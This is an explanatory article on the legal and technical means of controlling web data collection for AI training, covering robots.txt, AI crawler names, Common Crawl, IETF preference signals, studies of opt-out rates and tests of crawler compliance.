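# Legal and technical control over web data collection for AI training

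## How does web text reach an AI model, and where can it be stopped?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text comes from the public web, where programs called crawlers automatically visit pages, follow their links and store copies. Scraping is a broader term for any automated copying from websites.

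The first web crawlers appeared in the early 1990s, when they measured the size of the web and indexed its pages for search engines, according to an overview of US scraping law by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Most site owners had reason to welcome search crawlers, since being indexed brings visitors. Crawlers that collect AI training text don't offer that benefit, because the text goes into a product that may answer a reader's question without a visit to the site. In August 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a way for site owners to refuse its crawler, and refusals have grown since (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*). Owners, rightholders and governments have also turned to technical blocks, contracts, lawsuits and statutes. How much each can achieve depends first on where it acts between the published page and the trained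 model.

### From page to model

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article and a crawler finds a link to it. If the crawler's operator follows the usual convention, the crawler first fetches robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site that lists which pages particular crawlers may fetch. The crawler then requests the article from the newspaper's server. The request includes a user agent, the name the crawler gives for itself, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. Any program can send any name, so OpenAI also publishes the internet addresses its crawlers use, and a site can check whether a request labeled GPTBot came from one of them.

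The server either sends the page or refuses with an error code. Some paywalls send the full article and then hide it with a script that runs in the reader's browser, so a crawler that doesn't run the script stores the whole text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found millions of articles from the New York Times, the Economist and other publications in the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the web on a large scale. Common Crawl answered in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that its crawler does not go behind paywalls or log in to websites. Both accounts can be true if the servers sent the full text before the paywall scripts hid it.

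The copy now goes into an archive, either the developer's own or one that many developers share. It is still a web page, full of menus, adverts and layout code. To build a corpus, the body of text used for training, the developer extracts the readable text, removes duplicates and filters what remains. Each step discards a great deal. In Common Crawl's release for August 2026, the raw captures take up 84.78 tebibytes in compressed form and the extracted text 5.84, about a fifteenth. Filters can remove a similar share of what is left. The FineWeb-Edu corpus keeps only text with a high score for "educational quality", and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that 9.7 per cent of the text since 2022 in its parent corpus, FineWeb, would pass.

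So the flood article may well drop out of the training data for reasons unrelated to the newspaper's wishes. It may also stay in even if the newspaper objects. If forty other sites ran the same text, deduplication removes most of the copies, and the remaining one may come from a site that never refused collection.

Then the developer trains a model on the corpus. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Anything the model learned from the flood article is spread across its weights and mixed with the effects of all the other training text, so no file inside the model corresponds to the article. Models can still sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in their training data.

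### Training, search and retrieval

An AI company's programs may visit the newspaper's site for three purposes. The first is to collect text for training, as just described. The second is to index pages for search, which means building a catalogue that the company's chatbot can use to find sources. The third is retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches a page while answering a user and draws on its text without changing the model's weights. OpenAI runs GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User for these purposes, in that order. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

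OpenAI's crawlers have separate names because robots.txt rules address crawlers by name. The newspaper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. If OpenAI ran a single crawler, the newspaper would have to either supply the model or disappear from those answers. But the copying isn't always separate, because OpenAI says it may use one crawl for both purposes when a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. *AIPREF update*, a post about efforts to standardise such preferences, presents shared crawling as a benefit that standard terms could bring more widely, since a company could fetch a page once and each of its applications would use only the content whose stated preferences allow it.

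OpenAI and Anthropic treat retrieval differently. OpenAI considers ChatGPT-User visits user-initiated and warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to them. Anthropic lets sites refuse Claude-User, though doing so somewhat reduces their visibility when users search.

A change to the rules for OAI-SearchBot takes about a day to reach ChatGPT's search results. Anthropic says that refusing ClaudeBot applies to a site's "future materials", so text from earlier crawls appears to be unaffected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations without further selection, a page that ChatGPT-User fetched into a conversation could become training data, even though the site had refused GPTBot.

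### Common Crawl and other indirect routes

A page can reach a model whose developer never visited the site, probably most often through Common Crawl, an organisation that has operated since 2007. Its crawler, CCBot, crawls part of the web roughly every month, and anyone can download the results for free. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. When Common Crawl made its submission to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, it had accumulated over 250 billion pages, or about 10 petabytes. Many of these are repeat captures. Only about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to the archive.

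Common Crawl does not try to select good pages, so developers mostly work from cleaned versions that others have prepared, such as C4, RefineWeb and FineWeb. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, such material makes up over 80 per cent of the training corpora of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of Meta's Llama. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times cited a figure of 60 per cent for GPT-3 in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The figures probably differ because of how they were counted, since a developer can hold a lot of text from one source and still draw on it less often than on others during training. Both figures describe old models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that even developers who publish their models' weights often reveal little about the training data beyond the number of tokens.

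Even if the newspaper has a rule against GPTBot, OpenAI can still get the flood article. CCBot may have copied it, someone else may have cleaned the copy, and OpenAI may have downloaded the result. Adding a rule against CCBot would stop new captures but would not remove existing copies.

Web text can also reach AI developers through commercial suppliers. *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* (Law360) reports on a lawsuit from late 2026 in which the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data. No court has yet tested the accusation, but it fits a complaint by Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Bannister says that Anthropic,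 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to respect a new opt-out signal but have not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl.

Ordinary copying by people has the same effect on a smaller scale. In a position paper for a standards workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and because others quote and repost it. The company had an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dispute. A photographer whose pictures run in the newspaper cannot change the newspaper's robots.txt, and the newspaper cannot change the robots.txt of a forum where a reader pastes its article. Developers also obtain some text under licence, outside this path.

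### Where someone can step in

Someone could block web text or limit its use at five points between the page and the model, and different people control those points.

| Point | Who can act | What they can do | What stays out of reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Site owner | State which crawlers may fetch which pages, or for what use | Nothing yet, since no copy exists |
| Server response | Site owner, or a network company such as Cloudflare that handles the site's traffic | Refuse to send the page, or demand a login, a test or a payment | The copy, once the server has sent it |
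| Archive | The archive's operator; a court | Stop new captures, hide old ones, delete files | Copies that others have already downloaded |
| Corpus | Developer; a court or regulator with power over the developer | Leave out chosen sites, documents or passages | The effect on the weights, once training has run |
| Trained model | Developer; a court or regulator | Train a new model without the text, suppress some outputs, withdraw the model | Copies of the weights, if the developer has published them |

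Removal from an archive is slow and partial. Common Crawl describes its file format as immutable and says it cannot edit captures after publication without breaking the files' integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes the old captures inaccessible through its own search tools. In December 2024, more than six months after one request, the organisation's attorney wrote that about half of the content was gone, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*; other publishers received progress reports of 50, 70 and then 80 per cent. Tobitt notes that Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times articles, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that they were still available. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent a cease and desist letter demanding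 that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it already held.

Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives, so that people who use the archive know which owners object. One entry covers more than 900 news websites. Publishers want more than a notice, and News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) asks for swift removal on request and for terms of use that prohibit unauthorised use of the content, including for AI.

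A developer can still act on such objections when building the corpus, even if they arrived years after the crawl. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' robots.txt rules from January 2025 to crawls from earlier years, removing documents whose owners had since opted out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20 per cent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu came from domains that, by August 2025, barred CCBot from those same pages. A developer who uses FineWeb-Edu without a similar check trains on that text too.

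After training, the remaining options are expensive or crude. Deleting the flood article from the corpus does not change a finished model, and a new pretraining run without it costs about as much as the first. During training, the Apertus team used a method that suppressed verbatim recall of source text, even for passages repeated 128 times. This method addresses copied wording but does not stop the model from learning the facts in an article.

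### Requests, barriers and legal duties

The tools at these points work in three ways. One is to make a request, which states what the owner wants and leaves compliance to the other side. Robots.txt is a request because it cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. So is the signal that four large developers endorsed in the autumn of 2026, which OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes as a "voluntary effort". A request can also fail when the recipient is acting in good faith. The draft vocabulary for such signals from the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, acknowledges that a recipient will not know about a preference sent by a method it has not implemented.

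A barrier withholds the page from the crawler. It may be a login, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to let people through and stop programs), or a service that recognises crawlers and refuses them. Whether it works depends less on the crawler operator's good will than on the operator's skill at getting past it. Many sites combine barriers with requests such as robots.txt. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check both robots.txt and bot-protection services such as those of Cloudflare and Akamai. A barrier can also interfere with a request. Anthropic cautions that blocking its crawler's internet addresses may not secure a lasting opt-out, because the block also prevents the crawler from reading robots.txt.

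A legal duty binds a person or company through the threat of a lawsuit or fine, so it works only against someone the site owner can identify and bring before a court. It cannot block a crawler's visit, but it can cover text held where the owner has no control, such as in a developer's corpus.

The law can also give force to a request or a barrier. EU copyright law allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out in the proper form. In the United States the legal status of robots.txt is less settled, though Ropes & Gray cites scholars who argue that ignoring it could, under some conditions, breach a contract or support a tort claim. US law separately forbids circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, so some barriers have legal force that a request alone lacks.

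In June 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company disregarded the site's robots.txt directives, got past its limits on request rates, and broke a user agreement that prohibits commercial exploitation of the site. Reddit made no copyright claim because it does not own the copyright in its users' posts.

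## How do websites tell crawlers what they may take?

The robots.txt directives that Reddit accuses Anthropic of disregarding follow a convention from 1994. That year, after automated programs overwhelmed his site, the webmaster Martijn Koster proposed that site owners post instructions for these programs in a text file. Other webmasters helped develop the idea and search engines adopted it, as Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. It remained an informal standard until 2022, when the IETF made it a proposed standard, RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three Google employees, including Illyes.

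The convention began as a way to reduce the load on servers and was never meant to block access. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of the standard, Koster, Illyes and colleagues ask crawlers to honour the rules but state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They advise owners who need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password.

After OpenAI published the name GPTBot, site owners began to use robots.txt to list AI crawlers one by one, though they can only name the crawlers they have heard of. Google announced a name of its own in September 2023. By the end of that year, 48 per cent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute count that Lawenda cites in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

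### A sample file

Suppose the newspaper with the flood article posts this file at its robots.txt address:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The file has three groups of lines. Each group starts with a user-agent line that names a crawler, followed by rules about paths, the part of a web address after the site's name. The asterisk in "User-agent: *" stands for every crawler that has no group of its own, and the site uses "Disallow: /drafts/" to ask those crawlers to stay out of the drafts folder. In the next group, the site asks OpenAI's search crawler to stay out of the archive. In the group for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, because every path begins with a slash. "Allow: /press/" makes an exception for the press releases, because when two rules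 fit the same page, the crawler must follow the longer, more specific one.

| Page | OAI-SearchBot (search) | GPTBot (training) | A crawler the file does not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| /news/flood | May fetch | May not fetch | May fetch |
| /press/new-editor | May fetch | May fetch | May fetch |
| /archive/1998 | May not fetch | May not fetch | May fetch |
| /drafts/budget | May fetch | May not fetch | May not fetch |

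The bottom row shows that OAI-SearchBot may fetch the drafts, which would probably surprise the newspaper. A crawler that finds its own name ignores the asterisk group, so the newspaper would have to repeat the drafts rule under OAI-SearchBot to keep it out. Anyone who reads the file can also see that a drafts folder exists, and Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path makes it easier to find.

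The last column matters most for AI training. Common Crawl's CCBot and a start-up's training crawler unknown to the newspaper are both allowed to take the flood article. The newspaper could block crawlers by default by putting "Disallow: /" under the asterisk, then allow chosen ones by name, but that would also block new search engines, archives and researchers.

The standard also covers failed requests for the file. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, though after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing. Crawlers may store a copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours.

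### What the file cannot express

A website's robots.txt file specifies which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what the crawler's operator may do with them. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google repeated this in a video in October 2026. Sites can allow or block crawling by purpose when a company names a separate crawler for each one, as OpenAI does, but some crawlers serve several purposes. Google's search crawler has long supplied its AI products too, and both researchers and AI developers use Common Crawl's archive.

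A robots.txt file also covers only the site that hosts it. This matters for pictures, which often sit on a different server from the page that shows them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of captions and image addresses drawn from Common Crawl. Its makers extracted each image's address without considering the address of the page around it. If a newspaper uses an outside company to deliver its photographs, anyone who downloads the collection would check that company's robots.txt, if they checked any, rather than the newspaper's.

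Photographers and others who cannot edit a site's robots.txt attach notices to individual works instead. Among 4.8 million images with English captions, Lee and colleagues found that 2.27 per cent had a copyright entry in the metadata, 0.22 per cent had a copyright notice in the caption, and 0.09 per cent had one in the picture itself. The three groups barely overlapped, so a developer who checked only one place would miss most of the notices in the other two. The researchers also estimated that 9 to 13 per cent of the collection's images carry watermarks, which the software they tried detected poorly. A copyright notice is a weak sign of refusal, since it claims ownership without mentioning AI. The host site's terms of service are a stronger sign. About 60 per cent of the images from the fifty largest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, but a program that reads only robots.txt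 would miss those terms.

### Newer signals

Google-Extended, announced in 2023, is a name that websites can list in robots.txt to tell Google not to use their pages to train its Gemini models. The refusal also covers grounding, which means looking up pages to support an answer, in the Gemini app and in Google's cloud service Vertex AI. No separate crawler uses the name, so Google's existing crawlers still collect the pages, and the website keeps its place in Google Search. However, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), the refusal does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search.

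Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025 so that website owners could tell all companies at once which uses of their content they allow. The owner adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. Another label, ai-input, covers using a page to compose an AI answer. The IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) is an internet draft of such a scheme, a working document that lapses after six months unless renewed.

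A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another web standards body, finished the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) in May 2024. It lets owners declare a reservation under the EU copyright rule on text and data mining. They can do this in a file for the whole site, in a tag on one page, or in the header that a server sends with any file. The header is useful for single works that have no room for a tag, such as a photograph or a PDF, but it doesn't cover copies on someone else's server.

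Other schemes let site owners set conditions for use as well as refuse it. The IETF draft *AI.TXT*, one of several proposals with that name, lets the owner put preferences, licence terms, required attribution and rules for particular agents in one structured file. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, uses a line in robots.txt to point to a file of terms. The owner can use that file to ask for a fee per crawl or per AI answer, or only for a credit.

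Each of these signals works only as long as its recipients recognise it. Microsoft has treated NoArchive and NoCache, tags that owners place on individual pages, as a refusal of AI use. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites relying on those tags will lose their Microsoft opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to another signal. Owners who don't hear about the change will therefore lose that opt-out even though their tags are still in place.

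### The IETF's unfinished vocabulary

A common standard would solve much of this, and an IETF working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) has been trying to write one since January 2025. The group planned two documents, one defining a vocabulary of uses that an owner can allow or refuse and the other a method for attaching those preferences to web content. Both were first due in August 2025, but the group later moved the date to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

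The chairs of the IETF group found agreement harder to reach than they had expected. In slides from October 2025, they told the group that its last call, the final round for objections within the group, had failed. They said the group had earlier seemed to be converging, but then many new participants joined and the depth of the disagreement became clear. They thought AI training was the term most likely to win consensus. By March 2026, the group had removed many contentious terms. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, said in the minutes of an IETF (2026) meeting that the group made progress at its interim meetings and little between them.

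The September 2026 version of the vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three labels:

- **train-ai** means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Training a model that only classifies, ranks or scores things falls outside it.
- **ai-use** means feeding a work to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied the work directly.
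- **search** means using a work in an application that mainly selects works and sends people to them. The result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge its relevance. Summaries do not qualify.

An owner can answer yes or no to each label. A missing answer counts as "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat it. If two statements about the same work conflict, the refusal takes precedence. A separate agreement, such as a licence, can override both.

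With these labels, the newspaper could write "search=y, ai-use=n, train-ai=n". A search engine that followed this preference would still list the flood article with a link and an excerpt, but would not feed it to a model that writes summaries. The combination still permits some training, because allowing search also allows the training of models used only for search.

The ai-use label is the contested part. Keller and Thomson's August version lacked it, and the draft that restored it carries a warning that none of its contents reflect consensus. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that by early November the group had mostly agreed on a definition of search and was close to agreeing on one for training, but still disagreed about uses outside training.

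On 30 October 2026, without waiting for the working group's outcome, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a shared signal drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* extends the approach behind Google-Extended from one company to all of them. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but the user-agent line names a purpose, such as AI training, instead of a crawler. The rules about paths work as before. Cooper sees this familiar format as the main advantage, because many existing crawlers could read it sooner than the working group's own syntax. Owners would no longer have to keep adding new crawler names.

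Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one and people submit over a thousand a year. Cooper argues this may hardly matter. If the four companies deploy the signal by 2027, as they have promised, and website owners change their files to match, it will become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the working group decides.

But the same line may mean different things to different companies. OpenAI describes it as a preference about "foundational generative AI training" and will keep its existing crawler controls alongside it. According to Rijo, Google will also apply it to Gemini grounding. None of the four companies offers a matching signal for search or for AI answers. Cooper finds this gap notable because two of them hold almost the entire web search market and could have given websites a simple way to declare "search yes, training no".

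### The case against a standard, and for it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, opposes the AIPREF effort. In a June 2026 article republished by Techdirt, the EFF's Tori Noble argues that automated access is part of what makes the web open. Journalists scrape sites to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive preserves pages that would otherwise vanish, and shoppers use tools that compare prices. Noble warns that preference signals could become legally binding in some jurisdictions, which would let site owners veto uses that the law otherwise permits. An individual draft on end users, submitted to the IETF, also objects that such signals work in a layer of the network that few people see, where they can "quietly restrict access".

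Part of this objection does not apply to the current draft. The draft's three labels do not cover an archive that stores a page or a reporter who scrapes prices into a spreadsheet, because neither use trains or prompts a generative model. Crude rules that block crawlers by name do more damage to such uses. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, 18 to 53 per cent of the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name also block CCBot, whose archive also serves researchers. A good purpose signal would let those sites readmit CCBot.

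Noble's point is stronger for uses that do involve generative models. A tool that describes web pages to blind users could fall under ai-use if the tool, rather than the user, picks the page. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), an earlier version, listed accessibility, cultural heritage and education among the cases where a recipient might disregard a preference. The 2026 text leaves such exceptions to the recipient and the law, which suits a large company with lawyers better than a volunteer who maintains a screen reader.

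Publishers want the standard because the current system costs them money and leaves them with poor choices. Noble concedes that AI crawlers can slow sites down or knock them offline, that extra capacity is expensive, and that readers who get an AI summary may not visit the source. EDRLab, a European digital publishing organisation, points out that the dominant search engines combine ordinary results and AI answers in one service. A publisher who depends on search traffic can't easily refuse only the AI answers. The ai-use label would at least let the publisher ask to be left out of them.

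Some rightholders want more than the current labels offer. At the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), held in June, participants discussed a catch-all category as broad as text and data mining in EU law, which would let an owner refuse everything and then allow only the uses they understood. The September 2026 draft has no such category, so an owner who refuses all three labels still states no preference about uses that nobody has defined yet. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that two participants also asked for finer distinctions, particularly on how private agreements override a general signal. Publishers who sell licences need this so that their public refusal doesn't cancel a deal with a paying customer.

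### Who sets the opt-outs?

All these schemes rely on site owners to make a choice. In October 2026, Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, tested whether they do. The study took every domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded under the national endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A crawler collected each site's robots.txt, its home page's headers and tags, and any TDMRep or ai.txt file. A site counted as opting out if it refused a known AI crawler across the whole site, set ai-train=no, or explicitly refused in some other way. Rules that blocked every crawler did not count, because they do not mention AI use.

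Only 45,837 sites opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic, and counting blanket rules as well would raise the range only to between 1.19 and 4.03 per cent. Sites on a worldwide list of the most visited were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites, and 31.3 per cent of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. The high rates among news publishers are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary sites opt out.

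In every country, more than 93 per cent of the sites that opted out did so mainly through crawler names and Content Signals in robots.txt. TDMRep, which was built for opting out, was the main method for at most 1.73 per cent. Among sites that refused crawlers by name, 20 to 42 per cent refused only those of a single company.

To find out who had written each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that shop platforms, hosting companies and network providers generate for their customers. Defaults, meaning settings that apply unless the owner changes them, accounted for 78 per cent of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71 per cent in Slovakia. In the other three countries they accounted for 15 to 20 per cent. The share of a vendor's sites that opt out depends heavily on whether the vendor or the owner has to act:

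| Vendor | How its opt-out works | Share of its sites that use it |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop platform (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian sites) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

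These vendors serve different customers, and Lawenda's statistical models show associations, not causes. But the differences between those customers would have to be very large to explain a gap this wide. The timing of Shoptet's line also suggests that the platform, rather than its merchants, added it. Lawenda looked up 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that "search=yes, ai-train=no" appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The 23 merchants are very unlikely to have made the same decision independently within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 per cent. Platforms account for 90 per cent of the difference between the Czech Republic and Germany, and 84 per cent of the difference between Slovakia and Germany.

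The figures undercount opt-outs because they rely on lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and so rarely records sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Lawenda measured the gap using Slovakia's full register of domains, which is public. In a random sample of 10,000 registered domains, 7,787 were reachable. Of those, 4.30 per cent opted out, against 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the opt-outs.

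Including the missing sites also changes the estimate of who decides to opt out. In the Slovak sample, defaults produced 30 per cent of the opt-outs, far below the 71 per cent on the list, and files that matched neither a template nor another site's file produced 47 per cent. The top of the 15 to 78 per cent range therefore probably overstates the role of platforms, at least in Slovakia. But platforms may play a larger role than the files suggest, because 43 per cent of the seemingly individual files on the five lists looked machine-generated, and network-level blocking does not appear in the files that Lawenda collected. The other four countries have no comparable register, so nobody knows how many sites their lists miss.

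### Does a default express the owner's choice?

Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets for its customers "delegated consent". The term describes the practice fairly, but the customer may not have consented to anything. A merchant on Shoptet can change each of the three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training, yet only about 1 per cent of shops carry a line that permits all uses. This low share does not show that merchants approve of the default, because the line was at most about two months old when Lawenda's crawler visited, and many merchants had probably never opened the settings page. Roughly a third or more of the shops had no such line at all, and one cannot tell from the files whether their owners had removed it.

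A developer who wants more data could argue that it need not respect a refusal nobody chose. Parts of the advertising industry made a similar argument about Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track users across the web. After Microsoft announced in 2012 that its browser would turn the setting on by default, they said they would ignore it because it no longer reflected a user's choice. Developers could treat robots.txt the same way. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in the file shows only that it came from the server, so a crawler cannot tell from the file who wrote it. But any developer could use Lawenda's template-matching method to identify default preferences and ignore them.

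If a default refusal is weak evidence of what a merchant wants, so is the lack of a signal from a shop whose platform writes none. That shop's text is available for training only because its platform chose not to ask crawlers to stay away. A rule that discounts default refusals but treats default silence as permission favours the developer in both cases. Many site owners also lack the right to decide for the people whose work they publish, regardless of who wrote the file.

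It is an open question in Europe whether a default legally counts as the rightholder's own reservation. Lawenda describes two designs that could make it easier to answer. In one, the platform keeps the default but tells owners about it and explains how to change it. In the other, the platform asks each owner during sign-up. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owner of every new domain whether to block AI crawlers in its network. Asking probably produces fewer refusals than a default would, but each refusal comes from someone who saw the question.

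## Do crawlers obey, and can sites keep them out?

A refusal in robots.txt stops only crawlers whose operators choose to follow it. Researchers have tested which crawlers comply, mostly by setting up their own websites, telling crawlers to stay away and reading the server logs.

### Training crawlers

Most AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt in the most direct test. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two small websites and used robots.txt to refuse all crawlers on one and each known AI crawler by name on the other. Over the next six months, which a later version of the paper covers, nine AI crawlers visited on their own. Seven obeyed, including those that collect training text for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but crawled the pages anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once and never fetched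 the file.

Most of the AI crawlers on the researchers' list never visited, so their behavior remains unknown. One of these is the crawler of Webz.io, which sells web data and promises to respect robots.txt. The researchers would also have missed any crawler that identified itself as a browser.

Crawlers also obey less as a site's rules become stricter, according to an experiment cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Taein Kim and others changed the robots.txt of a live site and found that some bots followed only some of its directives. Bots that gather data for search-engine marketing obeyed most often, search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI bots were in between. Some of the apparent disobedience came from impostors using a well-behaved crawler's name.

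In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for breaches by testing whether AI models had memorised 2,622 sentences from websites in nine categories. They found 382 in closed-weight models and 93 in open-weight ones. Some came from news sites that refuse AI crawlers, such as al.com and pennlive.com. This is weak evidence of disobedience, because a developer could have collected the text before the site refused crawlers or obtained it through Common Crawl. Many sites accidentally leave the Common Crawl route open. Cui and colleagues counted 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler and its rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

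### Assistants and disguised visitors

Programs that fetch pages to answer a user's question are less likely to follow robots.txt than training crawlers, and OpenAI's program, ChatGPT-User, has become less compliant. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their sites in November 2024, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and complied. Cui and colleagues later found it fetching disallowed pages from their server, while OpenAI still promised in its documentation that it would comply. OpenAI has since dropped that promise for visits that users initiate.

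*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which ran from September to November 2026. The researchers asked AI services about pages on two servers of their own. They put a different tag in the address they gave each service, so they could trace a request to its service whatever name it carried. They never saw ChatGPT-User request robots.txt. Anthropic's Claude-User had read the file within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. The program of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, identified itself as ordinary browsers and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. None of the requests the researchers traced to it was for robots.txt.

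Both servers admitted all crawlers, so the experiment shows which programs check the rules but not what Claude-User does when a site refuses it. Still, a program that never reads the rules cannot be following them. None of the services slowed down when a server returned an error with a request to wait.

Smaller operators complied even less often. Thousands of third-party apps run inside ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues traced their web requests to 23 crawlers. One fetched robots.txt and obeyed it, while twenty never fetched it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, says 15 per cent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden addresses, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about such visits, so its figure deserves some caution.

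A chatbot can also return a site's text without visiting the site. Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and showed each visiting program a different set of details. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. When a chatbot later said "Los Angeles", the researchers knew which crawler had supplied the text. They matched 18 chatbots to crawlers this way:

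- Ten chatbots returned details that the researchers had shown only to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Bing or Brave. Some of the chatbots' makers, including those of Qwen and Perplexity, had not disclosed that they used Google's results.
- Six returned details from visitors that gave a browser's name. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to rotate through a long list of such names.

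After two months the researchers took half the sites offline and put a blanket refusal on the rest. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups. The chatbots did not necessarily break any rule, since the copies dated from before the refusals. A newspaper that refuses every AI crawler therefore won't remove its earlier articles from chatbot answers, and its new articles can still reach those answers through a search engine.

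Most of this retrieval does not change the models' weights. Training crawlers have more effect on what frontier models learn, and the best-known ones mostly obey. Sites have less control over training data that comes from unidentified crawlers or from copies others have already made.

### Technical blocks

A site can block crawlers instead of trusting them to obey its rules. Every method of blocking has drawbacks, including turning away some visitors the site would have wanted.

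| Block | What it stops | What it costs the site | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by user agent | Crawlers that give their real names | Keeping the list of names current | Search engines that use one crawler for search and AI |
| Refusal by network address | Crawlers on known addresses, whatever name they give | Studying logs and updating the list | People and small services on the same network |
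| Browser check or CAPTCHA | Programs that don't behave like a browser or can't pass the test | Delays, lost readers, often a supplier's fee | Blind readers, users of unusual browsers, archives |
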